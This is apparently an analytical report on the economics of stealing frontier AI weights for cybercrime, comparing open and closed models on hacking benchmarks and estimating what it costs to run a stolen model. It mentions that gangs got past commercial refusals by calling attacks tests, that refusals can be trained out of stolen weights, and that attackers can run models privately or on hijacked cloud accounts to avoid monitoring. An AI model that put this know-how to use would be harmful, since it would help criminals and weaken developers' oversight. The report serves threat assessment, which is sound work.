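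A stolen account gives criminals cheap access to a capable commercial model, but the provider monitors its use. Criminals can run open models privately, though the best ones need expensive hardware. A gang might use the commercial model to translate a victim's documents and a smaller open model, run privately, to write the extortion message.

Hiding its chats from the AI developer would not have helped Aurora much. Gambit and CloudSEK got the chat logs from the group's own exposed server, and CloudSEK traced the ransom money through cryptocurrency records. If the group had used stolen weights, the same logs could still have been on that server. OALABS got the files of Uren's hacker from his own machine. A developer's logs are an extra risk for a careful gang, but carelessness elsewhere was enough to expose Aurora and Uren's hacker.

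### Whether renting means criminals don't need weights

Criminals rent commercial models, get past the refusals by lying, and make money. Aurora didn't use the best model it could have rented. This doesn't establish that criminals have no use for stolen weights.

Saxe, discussing GLM-5.2, thinks that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any one task, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. On this view, criminals have rented monitored models because no private model was good enough, so their past choices don't show what they would do if they had a capable one.

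The dates partly support him. The 17 extortions that Anthropic reported took place by August 2025, and Gambit's Aurora logs end in May 2026. GLM-5.2 came out that June and GLM-5.3 in August. These hackers chose commercial models when the open ones were considerably weaker, so their choice doesn't show that they didn't care about monitoring.

However, the reply only helps the case for stealing weights if criminals chose commercial models for their ability, and they might have chosen them for convenience. A commercial account works within minutes and needs no hardware, and Cursor comes with software that lets the model run commands and edit code. Stolen weights come with none of this. A gang that rents for convenience would find a stolen frontier model even less appealing than a free open one, because it would have to steal the files and then find enough hardware to run them.

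The release of GLM-5.3 makes it possible to test these explanations. If criminals rented commercial models because there were no good private ones, many of the better-equipped gangs should now be moving to GLM-5.3, whereas most will stay where they are if they rented for convenience. It is too early to tell which is happening. Investigators will also miss many gangs that switch, since a private model leaves no record with a developer. Sysdig, the security company that analysed the JadePuffer extortion campaign, couldn't identify the model behind it. But criminals who leave their servers open will still expose whatever model they use, so the next few finds like Gambit's should help test the explanations.

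Either result would give criminals little reason to steal weights. If gangs stay with commercial accounts, that would show they don't value privacy enough to run their own model. If they switch to open models, they would get that privacy for free, and stolen weights would offer them only whatever extra ability they have over the open models.

That difference has to be measured from what criminals already get out of AI. Suppose a gang manages 10 break-ins a month without AI and 14 with a rented model, a gain in the middle of Gambit's estimate. If a stolen frontier model would raise the number to 16, the theft would add two break-ins a month, since the rented model already provides the other four. The benefit would be larger for a gang whose work is blocked by commercial safeguards. Aurora wasn't one of them, since its hackers got past nearly every refusal by saying the attack was a test.

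## How far open models trail the closed frontier at hacking

Researchers measure capability lag as the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed model on the same tests. They usually find an older closed model that scored about the same as a new open one and count the months between their releases. For example, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and on several hacking tests it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so the lag was four months.

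Most estimates from 2026 put open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier at hacking. The tests behind these estimates differ a great deal, and some point to a much larger gap in ability than "four months" suggests.

### Measurements up to July 2026

In April, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research estimated that open models trailed the best closed models at hacking by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The estimate was based on 291 hacking tasks and testing with ten professional security experts. The best closed models at the time, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, succeeded half the time at tasks that would take an expert about three hours.

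The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a more detailed comparison in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as breaking an encryption scheme or taking a program apart to see how it works. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 need ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2, released four months after Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, matched them at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model that was five months older.

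AISI also tested models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers both kinds of test. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

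AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from February or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would repeat them.

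The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also placed the model level with Opus 4.6, but included scores for newer closed models. On the ExploitBench test, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, Opus 4.8 38 percent, GPT-5.5 41 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches towards a full exploit. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, when the attacker can run any commands on the victim's machine.

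Later in July, AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in this comparison. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had finished it in six or seven. However, CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on 20 of them on average. The 32 percent score therefore reflects partial progress toward exploits, which is of little use to a criminal.

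### GLM-5.3 and after

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work. It had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, by having it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's relative ability, because Anthropic had retrained Fable 5 to refuse offensive hacking.

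In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Anthropic's researchers reported a closer result on September 29. In 410 attempts at ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview built 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic also has a private test in which the model must take control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed them all, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Tom's Hardware adds that Mythos Preview succeeded on 6 percent and Kimi K3 on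 none. Anthropic has a commercial reason to make a free competitor look dangerous, but these results are also poor publicity for Anthropic, because the model it withheld from the public in April was barely ahead of one that anybody could download by the end of August.

GLM-5.3 can also do this kind of work outside a benchmark. A fix for a software flaw sometimes appears in public source code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox.

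Irregular's results in October were less impressive. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 simulated attacks at least once, each consisting of several stages that depend on one another. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.2 had completed none, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). But leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate assessments, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The sets of scenarios weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Help Net Security. Counting from that date would put GLM-5.3 about eight months behind on long attacks, twice CAISI's estimate.

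Epoch AI's estimate falls in between. Epoch combines hacking benchmarks into a single index, and according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) had published the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* by October 23.

In November the evaluation company Vals AI tested an open DeepSeek model and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model restricted to approved users, on two simulated company networks that it had built. Attackers could reach one through a public website, while the harder one required them to break into one company to get into another. Overall, the OpenAI model achieved about 81 percent of the goals and DeepSeek 73 percent. On the harder network the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek 21, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape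 gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a Wired report. If the overall figures average the two networks, DeepSeek probably did about as well as the restricted model on the easier one.

### Why the estimates differ

| Tester and month (2026) | Open model | Kind of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, April | Open models as a group | 291 tasks, rated by the time an expert needs | 5.7 |
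| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack on a network | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks combined | 4 |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's own assessment | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

Task length explains much of the gap. Open models do best on short, self-contained problems and fall behind on long attacks. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 had comparable technical depth to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on individual problems but couldn't carry its progress through a long chain of steps. Small differences in reliability add up over such a chain. Two models that get each step right 99 and 95 percent of the time would look almost the same on a single step, but without retries the first would complete a 32-step attack about 72 percent of the time and the second only about 19 percent.

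Some tests are also too easy to separate the best models. The Israeli firm A Security had seven models look for 14 vulnerabilities it had planted in each of several web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent per run, GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both found 86 percent, and the other closed models did worse, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm built the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. This is good evidence that open models are excellent at finding ordinary web flaws, so a gang that mostly attacks badly built websites has little reason to steal closed weights. But the closed models in the test came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none was a restricted model.

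Training matters too. Zhipu had GLM-5.3 practise finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and it did far better than Kimi K3 on that kind of work. It may have advanced less at moving through networks. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws planted in open-source software, memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that researchers examined, according to Help Net Security. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily distort the lag, but scores on well-known software may overstate how good either kind of model is at finding flaws in a victim's private systems.

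The way researchers calculate the lag can also bias it. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post on methods, notes that the first model to pass a given score will often be one that got lucky. Benchmarks typically include more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at an early lucky score, which makes the lag look longer than it is. Testers disagree on whether open models are further behind at hacking than at other things. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January, shorter than its figure for hacking. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which it placed four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

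The differences in lag affect whether a thief can break even. The hypothetical gang described earlier needed 3.75 months to recover the $300,000 it spent on the theft. To break even, it would need to have the stolen model running about a week after release if the lag were four months, but could take more than three months if the lag were seven.

### What a lag in months leaves out

Closed models are improving quickly, so a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus found that the length of task AI can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and it estimates that open models lag by the same 5.7 months. On those figures, an open model can handle tasks half as long as the best closed model can. If the closed model can do tasks that take an expert three hours, the open one can do tasks that take an hour and a half. Two doublings later, closed models would manage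 12-hour tasks and open ones 6-hour tasks. The difference would have grown from an hour and a half to six hours, even though the lag stayed the same.

A pass-or-fail test can show an even sharper difference. On December 1, AISI reported results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which it had spent five months designing. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with automated security software on its machines and no deliberately planted way to break in. The model had to recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research part of the network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2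 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

AISI attached several caveats, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out. They don't all matter equally to a thief:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. An ordinary customer would have had to get past them, but a thief with the weights could train away the refusals and wouldn't have to run any separate filters.
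- A mistake in the network's router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they never had to break in from outside. Many gangs start from stolen passwords anyway, as Aurora did.
- Nobody was defending the network. It had automated protection but no security staff, and a real company's staff might have noticed an intruder that took a median of 15.4 hours (for GPT-6.2 Astra) or 42.6 hours (for GPT-6 Astra). This caveat applies to thieves as much as to anyone else.
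- The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and ran without one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords. Most companies' networks look very different, though many of them are also less well protected.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, Zero Energy is the best evidence that a stolen frontier model could do something that open models can't. AISI expects open models with comparable abilities to appear in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. GPT-6 Astra came out around September 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, so AISI's forecast implies a lag of about 4 to 15 months.

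That range is so wide because the published lags measure how long open models took to match what closed models did in the past. A thief needs to know how long today's best model will stay ahead, and nobody can measure that until an open model catches up. The past year's record suggests four to eight months, but open models could take longer to match an unusually large jump at the frontier, and the next open model could also come out a few weeks after the theft.

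### What a withheld model adds

A thief would gain most from a model that no account can buy, because the gang's best alternative is then a weaker model.

In spring 2026, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 did so on two, and no other model tested did so on any, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. (Anthropic's later figure of 56 in 410 counts attempts rather than flaws, so it isn't comparable.) Seunghyun Lee, a co-creator of the benchmark who has reported over 20 browser vulnerabilities, read the transcripts and compared Mythos Preview to a fairly competent browser security researcher. He said it had reproduced one vulnerability that human researchers had failed to crack for over a year. Until GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August, a gang with the stolen weights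 would have had something like that researcher's ability, while other criminals would have had to use GPT-5.5 or something weaker.

A thief might get more time than the published lag suggests, because the lag starts at a model's announcement and developers have the model before then. Stealing a model a month before its announcement would give the thief an extra month before open models caught up, as long as the developer didn't notice.

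Today the obvious equivalents are OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which the company announced on November 5 and offers only to selected customers, and any models the leading companies have not announced yet. However, restricted models aren't always far ahead. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak was also restricted, and it beat a free model by only 8 percentage points overall in the Vals test. Developers publish few details about models they withhold, so a gang can't easily tell how far ahead a model is before stealing it.

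The advantage can also shrink even if open models don't improve, because defenders with early access find and fix the flaws a thief would look for. Companies and other organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A post that Mediafax reproduces describes a study that compared 13 of the large companies involved with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. The study estimated that the 13 disclosed roughly 36 extra flaws per company a month on a base of 29, an increase of about 120 percent. The estimate fell to about 40 percent when the comparison group was 26 large firms from outside China. Disclosing a flaw doesn't ensure that every customer installs the fix, so a gang with the same model could still have found plenty to attack.

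### Moonshot's filter

Open models had been catching up at hacking through 2025 and the first half of 2026, but one developer has now chosen to slow its own progress. On October 24, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and hacking exercises from later stages of training. It kept the general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5 percent, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

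Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in hacking. Its method is harder to get around than a refusal, which a criminal can cheaply remove from an open model because the knowledge is still there. If the developer never taught the model the skill, the criminal would have to collect suitable material and train a model with around three trillion parameters on it, which is beyond nearly all gangs. The filtered model still scored 81 percent, presumably because general coding ability carries over to hacking.

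If other developers did the same, the lag would probably grow, and a stolen frontier model would keep its value for longer. But the lag depends on the best open model, so a single developer can keep it short. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to be good at hacking, and DeepSeek's models did well in the November tests and show no sign of a similar filter. Criminals who find Kimi K3.1 Pro disappointing can download one of those models instead.

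China's draft export controls from October could change this. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious programs and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. If the final rules covered the published weights of general models with strong hacking skills, Zhipu and DeepSeek might have to filter theirs too. GLM-5.3 would remain available because people have already downloaded it, so criminals would keep roughly the abilities of Mythos Preview while closed models moved further ahead.

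## What it costs to run a stolen frontier model

RAND's 2024 estimate implies that a thief could run a stolen model for less than $5 per million tokens, a trivial sum compared with the cost of the theft. Inference has since become cheaper. By the summer of 2026, a very large company with its own chips could run Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 for about 11 cents per million tokens, according to *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm.

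Prices that low depend on many customers sharing the same chips day and night. A gang with a stolen model may be its only user. The gang has to load the whole model onto chips before it can generate anything, and if it rents the chips, it pays by the hour however little it uses them. Its cost per token therefore depends on how many chips the model needs and how busy the gang can keep them.

### Memory and linked chips

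To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it:

**Memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter**

Kimi K3 is a good stand-in for closed models because Moonshot has published its size, 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights rounded to half a byte each. Rounding all of them would bring the total down to 1.4 terabytes, but the files take 1.56 terabytes because some parts of the model need more precision, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide by the chip rental company Spheron.

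Most of K3's parameters are in 896 blocks called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for each token. This saves computing time but not memory, because the next token might need any of the 896.

The chips also need working memory. A server normally stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation to avoid recomputing them, and a long attack produces very long conversations. K3's design needs less of this memory than usual, but Spheron still recommends well over 100 gigabytes for several long conversations at once.

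No single chip has nearly enough memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so 1.4 terabytes would need at least ten, and the real files need twelve. The chips need very fast links because they constantly pass results to one another as they work through the model's layers. Companies sell and rent them in servers of eight linked chips, so in practice the model needs two H200 servers. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the official settings for running K3 on a popular free serving program, includes this setup and notes that the servers must be connected by a specialised network called InfiniBand.

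Newer chips have more memory, so one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips is enough to run K3. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes between them, about 25 too few, so K3 needs two such servers. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, from the hosting company Umans AI, also found this. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but that advice is for businesses serving many customers, so a gang could ignore it.

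### What the chips cost to rent

At $2 per chip-hour, sixteen H200s would cost $23,040 for a 30-day month (16 × $2 × 720 hours). Two dollars was about the going rate for the newest chips in October 2024, but prices have more than doubled since. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked the listed prices of 75 providers. The table below uses its median prices for November 2026 for chips rented without a long commitment.

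| Nvidia chips | Total memory | Holds Kimi K3? | Price per chip-hour | 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × B200 | 1,536 GB | No | $7.99 | n/a |
| 8 × B300 | 2,304 GB | Yes | $9.32 | $53,683 |
| 16 × H200 | 2,256 GB | Yes | $4.61 | $53,107 |
| 16 × B200 | 3,072 GB | Yes | $7.99 | $92,045 |
| 32 × H100 | 2,560 GB | Yes, with little to spare | $3.92 | $90,317 |

The cheapest ways to run K3 privately therefore cost about $54,000 a month, more than twice the $23,040 estimate. A gang could pay less if it accepted more restrictive terms. The median price for reserved B300s is $5.02 per chip per hour, or about $29,000 a month, but the gang would have to commit for a fixed period. On November 12, Spheron was offering a B300 server for $53.92 an hour, or about $39,000 a month, but could take the server back without notice. Each chip holds a different part of the model, so losing one stops the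 model from running.

Prices also vary a lot between providers. In October, Thunder Compute found B300s listed from $7.10 an hour at the start-up Modal to $17.80 at Amazon. The lowest price may not be available, because only 10 percent of the B300 listings that Sarı tracked were confirmed to be in stock. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared trying to rent a cluster of chips to trying to buy drugs.

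### How big closed models are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, and the outside estimates are poor. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. A model has to store obscure facts because it can't work them out by reasoning, and larger models can store more. Li compared the scores of 93 open models with their known sizes and used the relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models.

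The first version of the study estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* reproduced the work and found that the scoring code didn't match the study's description and that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, a number the paper also warned against trusting. Li agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li's revised version gives only a range, from about a third of the central estimate to about three times it.

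*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a different method, measuring how well models complete sentences from famous books, but it gives only minimum sizes. These are of limited use to a thief, who needs to know the most hardware the model could require.

The cost depends heavily on the model's size, which is uncertain. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters takes 0.75 terabytes and fits on one H200 server, which costs about $27,000 a month. A model with 9.7 trillion parameters takes 4.85 terabytes and needs three B300 servers, which cost about $161,000 a month. Both would need about twice the memory if the developer stores the weights at one byte each and the model works badly when they are rounded further. A thief would learn the size from the files, but only after paying for the theft.

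Lambert's guess that Mythos would cost $10,000 a day to run is reasonable on these figures, though it seemed far from RAND's estimate. A B300 server costs about $1,800 a day, so $10,000 would pay for five or six servers, or 40 to 48 chips. That is more than K3 needs but fewer than the 64 chips Moonshot recommends.

### A private server against paying per attempt

A gang that uses a commercial model pays only for the tokens it uses, and an attack doesn't cost much. AISI calculated from the developers' advertised prices that a 100-million-token attempt at its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made much less progress. Vals AI's attempts cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, according to Mediafax.

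Dividing the monthly cost of a B300 server by these prices gives the number of attempts a month above which a private server would save money.

| Paying per attempt | Price | Attempts a month that would cost as much as the server |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, official price | $85 | About 630 |
| GLM-5.2, official price | $46 | About 1,170 |
| GPT-6 Sol (Vals AI) | $17 to $46 | 1,170 to 3,160 |
| DeepSeek (Vals AI) | $2 to $3 | 17,900 to 26,800 |
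| Claude Opus, stolen account at 97 percent off | $2.55 | About 21,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, official price | $1.19 | About 45,000 |

Even the lowest figure, 630 attempts a month, means 21 a day, and the server also has to be fast enough to run them. SemiAnalysis measured K3's speed on recorded sessions of AI coding agents. These resemble hacking sessions because the model mostly re-reads earlier parts of a long conversation. The result for B300 chips works out to about 21 million tokens per chip per hour. At that rate, eight chips could process about 123 billion tokens a month, enough for roughly 1,230 of AISI's attempts.

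A B300 server would therefore have to be busy about half the time to match the price of Opus and nearly all the time to match GLM-5.2. Even at full capacity, each attempt would cost about $44, more than with stolen accounts or DeepSeek.

The two H200 servers cost almost the same to rent but are far slower. SemiAnalysis' figures for the H200 imply only about 29 attempts a month, at more than $1,800 each. The test may understate the H200's performance because it had only about one user at a time, but the H200 is at a real disadvantage because it can't calculate directly with half-byte weights and has to expand them as it goes. H100s have the same problem. Spheron cites a test in which 32 of them generated a total of 14 tokens per second across four conversations. At Spheron's prices, that comes to about $1,400 per million tokens generated, compared with $6.65 on a B300 server running K3's successor.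 A gang that chose its chips by the hourly price could end up paying about 200 times as much per token.

### Idle time and batching

Most gangs wouldn't keep a server busy. The B300 server costs about $1,800 per attempt at 30 attempts a month, and about $5,400 at ten. The chips also sit idle during parts of an attack. A model that has started a network scan can't do much until the results come back, and in a real break-in the hackers may have to wait days for an employee to log in.

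Commercial providers avoid this waste by batching, or processing many users' requests together. The chips read the weights from memory once and use them for the whole batch, so each extra user costs little. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that a single user on eight chips similar to the B300 got 111 tokens per second. Spheron's B300 server handled 64 requests at once and produced 2,073 tokens per second in total, about 32 for each request. A gang running one conversation at a time would get faster replies, but only about a twentieth of the output it could get for the same money.

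A server produces more tokens in total when it handles many conversations at once, but each conversation runs more slowly. On another Nvidia system, chips produced five times as many tokens when each user got 30 per second as when each got 150, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*. Hackers who leave attacks running overnight can accept the slower speed. This suits a gang attacking dozens of companies at once, but a gang with one or two victims has too few conversations to benefit.

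### The software to run it

A thief who works out the architecture from the weights still needs software that runs the model well. Moonshot shared K3's architecture with vLLM's developers before the release, and engineers from Nvidia and AMD helped write the code. They had to redesign part of vLLM's memory management because K3 keeps track of long conversations in an unusual way. Each of K3's design choices shifts the cost of running it elsewhere (vLLM, 2026). A thief who stole a closed model with an equally unusual design would have to solve similar problems without the developer's help.

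A small second model can make a large one run faster. Inferact, a partner of vLLM, trained one to predict K3's next few tokens, which K3 then checks all at once. This raised the speed for a single user from 111 to 331 tokens per second on eight chips. A thief who didn't also steal the closed developer's small model would have to train one or accept the slower speed.

A small setup mistake can also make a model useless for hacking. A model acts on a computer by writing commands in a set format, which the serving software has to recognise. K3's format differs from that of Moonshot's earlier models. If someone leaves the server set to the older format, it starts normally and shows no warning, but it doesn't recognise the model's commands. The operator of an open model can look up the right setting, but a thief without the developer's documentation would have to find it by trial and error.

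If a stolen model was built for custom chips, the thief would also have to rewrite the code that runs it. Google runs Gemini on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. The weights are numbers, so a thief can move them to Nvidia chips, but code written for Google's or Amazon's chips won't run there. The rewritten version might lose speed or accuracy, as K3 does when it runs on H100s.

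None of this would stop a competent team. A slow, basic version is much easier to write than a fast one, and AI coding agents can do much of the work. But slow software makes every attempt more expensive, and improving it uses up some of the few months before open models catch up. This is a bigger problem for a stolen model than for an open one, because the developer and the serving companies have usually prepared the software for an open model by the day it comes out.

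### Ways round the cost

A gang could halve the memory the model needs by rounding its weights further, from half a byte each to a quarter of a byte. But models usually get worse when rounded that far, and even a small loss of reliability can make a long attack fail. The gang could also train a smaller model to imitate the stolen one. That would take more computing power and skill, and the smaller model would probably lack some of the ability that made the original worth stealing.

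It could also keep the model in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips. A user on Hugging Face suggested putting K3's experts on a second-hand server with 16 channels of older memory and adding one or two old graphics cards for the rest. The user estimated that K3 would read about 25 gigabytes for each token. That kind of memory can deliver at most about 400 gigabytes a second, which would allow 16 tokens per second. Spheron counts twice as many active parameters in K3, which would halve the speed to about eight. Spheron thinks no such trick makes K3 practical on a desktop computer. At eight tokens per second, a model could write a ransom note or a short program, but a long attack would take weeks because the model would also have to read everything its tools returned.

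Renting by the hour is more promising. A B300 server costs about $75 an hour at the median price. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured, it could run about ten of AISI's attempts in parallel in six hours. Spheron suggests allowing about 30 to 40 minutes to download K3 and about ten minutes to start it, though its guide describes a setup with 32 H100s. On those figures, a gang that saved up its work could make ten attempts for a little over $500, as long as it could find an available server and didn't have to wait for its victims.

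The gang could also hijack someone else's cloud account, as criminals do with stolen AI accounts. At Amazon's listed price, a B300 server would add about $3,400 a day to the account owner's bill, so the gang might lose access once somebody checked the bill. Many companies also don't have permission from their cloud provider to start machines that large. A gang would do better to hijack the account of an organisation that already rents AI servers, where extra use would be harder to notice.

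Rented and hijacked servers bring back some of the risk that stolen weights were supposed to remove. A company that rents the gang a server has its payment details and may have a copy of the disk. Uploading the 1.56 terabytes of weights also takes time and could attract attention. On a hijacked server, the owner could cut the gang off, or another criminal could copy the weights.

### A small crew and a large one

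A crew of three that makes ten attempts a month could pay $850 for Claude Opus, or about $26 through stolen accounts at the steepest discount. Ten attempts on a rented server might cost $500 if the crew could run them all in one session, or about $3,000 if it needed the server for eight hours on five days. A crew that makes $30,000 a month can afford that. But it would also need someone who could get a large, undocumented model running across eight chips, and people with that skill can earn good money legally. For most small crews, the running cost is a reason to keep using accounts, unless the stolen model can do something they can't do through any account.

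The hypothetical gang described earlier, with an income of $400,000 a month, can afford $54,000 a month for a server. It would need to make hundreds of attempts a month before the server became cheaper than paying for Opus, so most of that money would buy privacy and the extra ability of a stolen model. The extra cost depends on what the gang would otherwise use. GLM-5.2 has about a quarter as many parameters as K3 and fits on one H200 server at a full byte per parameter, for about $27,000 a month. A gang that already ran it privately would pay about $27,000 more a month for a stolen model of K3's size, while a gang that relied on stolen accounts would pay nearly $54,000 more.

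The earlier example assumed an extra running cost of $20,000 a month, which let the gang recover the $300,000 it spent on the theft in 3.75 months. Recovering it would take about 4.1 months at $27,000 a month and about 6.5 at $54,000. Open models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so the gang might just break even at $27,000 and would probably lose money at $54,000. If the stolen model needed three B300 servers, the gang would lose money every month, because the $161,000 rent would exceed the extra $100,000 the model was expected to bring in. To avoid that, the gang would have to earn much more from each attack or find paying customers for the servers' idle hours.

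## Whether a stronger model would earn criminals more

A gang that pays $54,000 a month to run a stolen model has to earn a good deal more with it. The examples so far have assumed that better hacking brings in more money, which is true only if hacking is what limits the gang's income. An extortion gang also has to choose victims, go unnoticed, negotiate, collect the money and launder it.

Suppose the gang breaks into ten companies a month but has only enough negotiators to handle the richest eight. If two of those pay $200,000 each, the gang earns $400,000. With a stolen model it breaks into 20 companies but can still handle only eight, so it picks the richest eight of the 20. If two still pay and the average payment rises to $250,000, the gang earns $500,000, only 25% more from twice as many break-ins.

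At least one gang seems to have had more victims than it could handle. Guy Segal, who runs the incident response firm Sygnia, told Reuters that in October 2026 an American company agreed to pay a ransom, but the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently," and asked it to wait (*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, The Business Times, 2026). This is one anecdote, but it fits RUSI's view that ransomware gangs aren't short of victims.

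Gangs can also buy access to companies from brokers who have already broken in, which Saxe describes as part of the criminal economy. If a broker charges $2,000 per company, a model that finds ways into ten more companies each month saves the gang $20,000 a month, however impressive the hacking.

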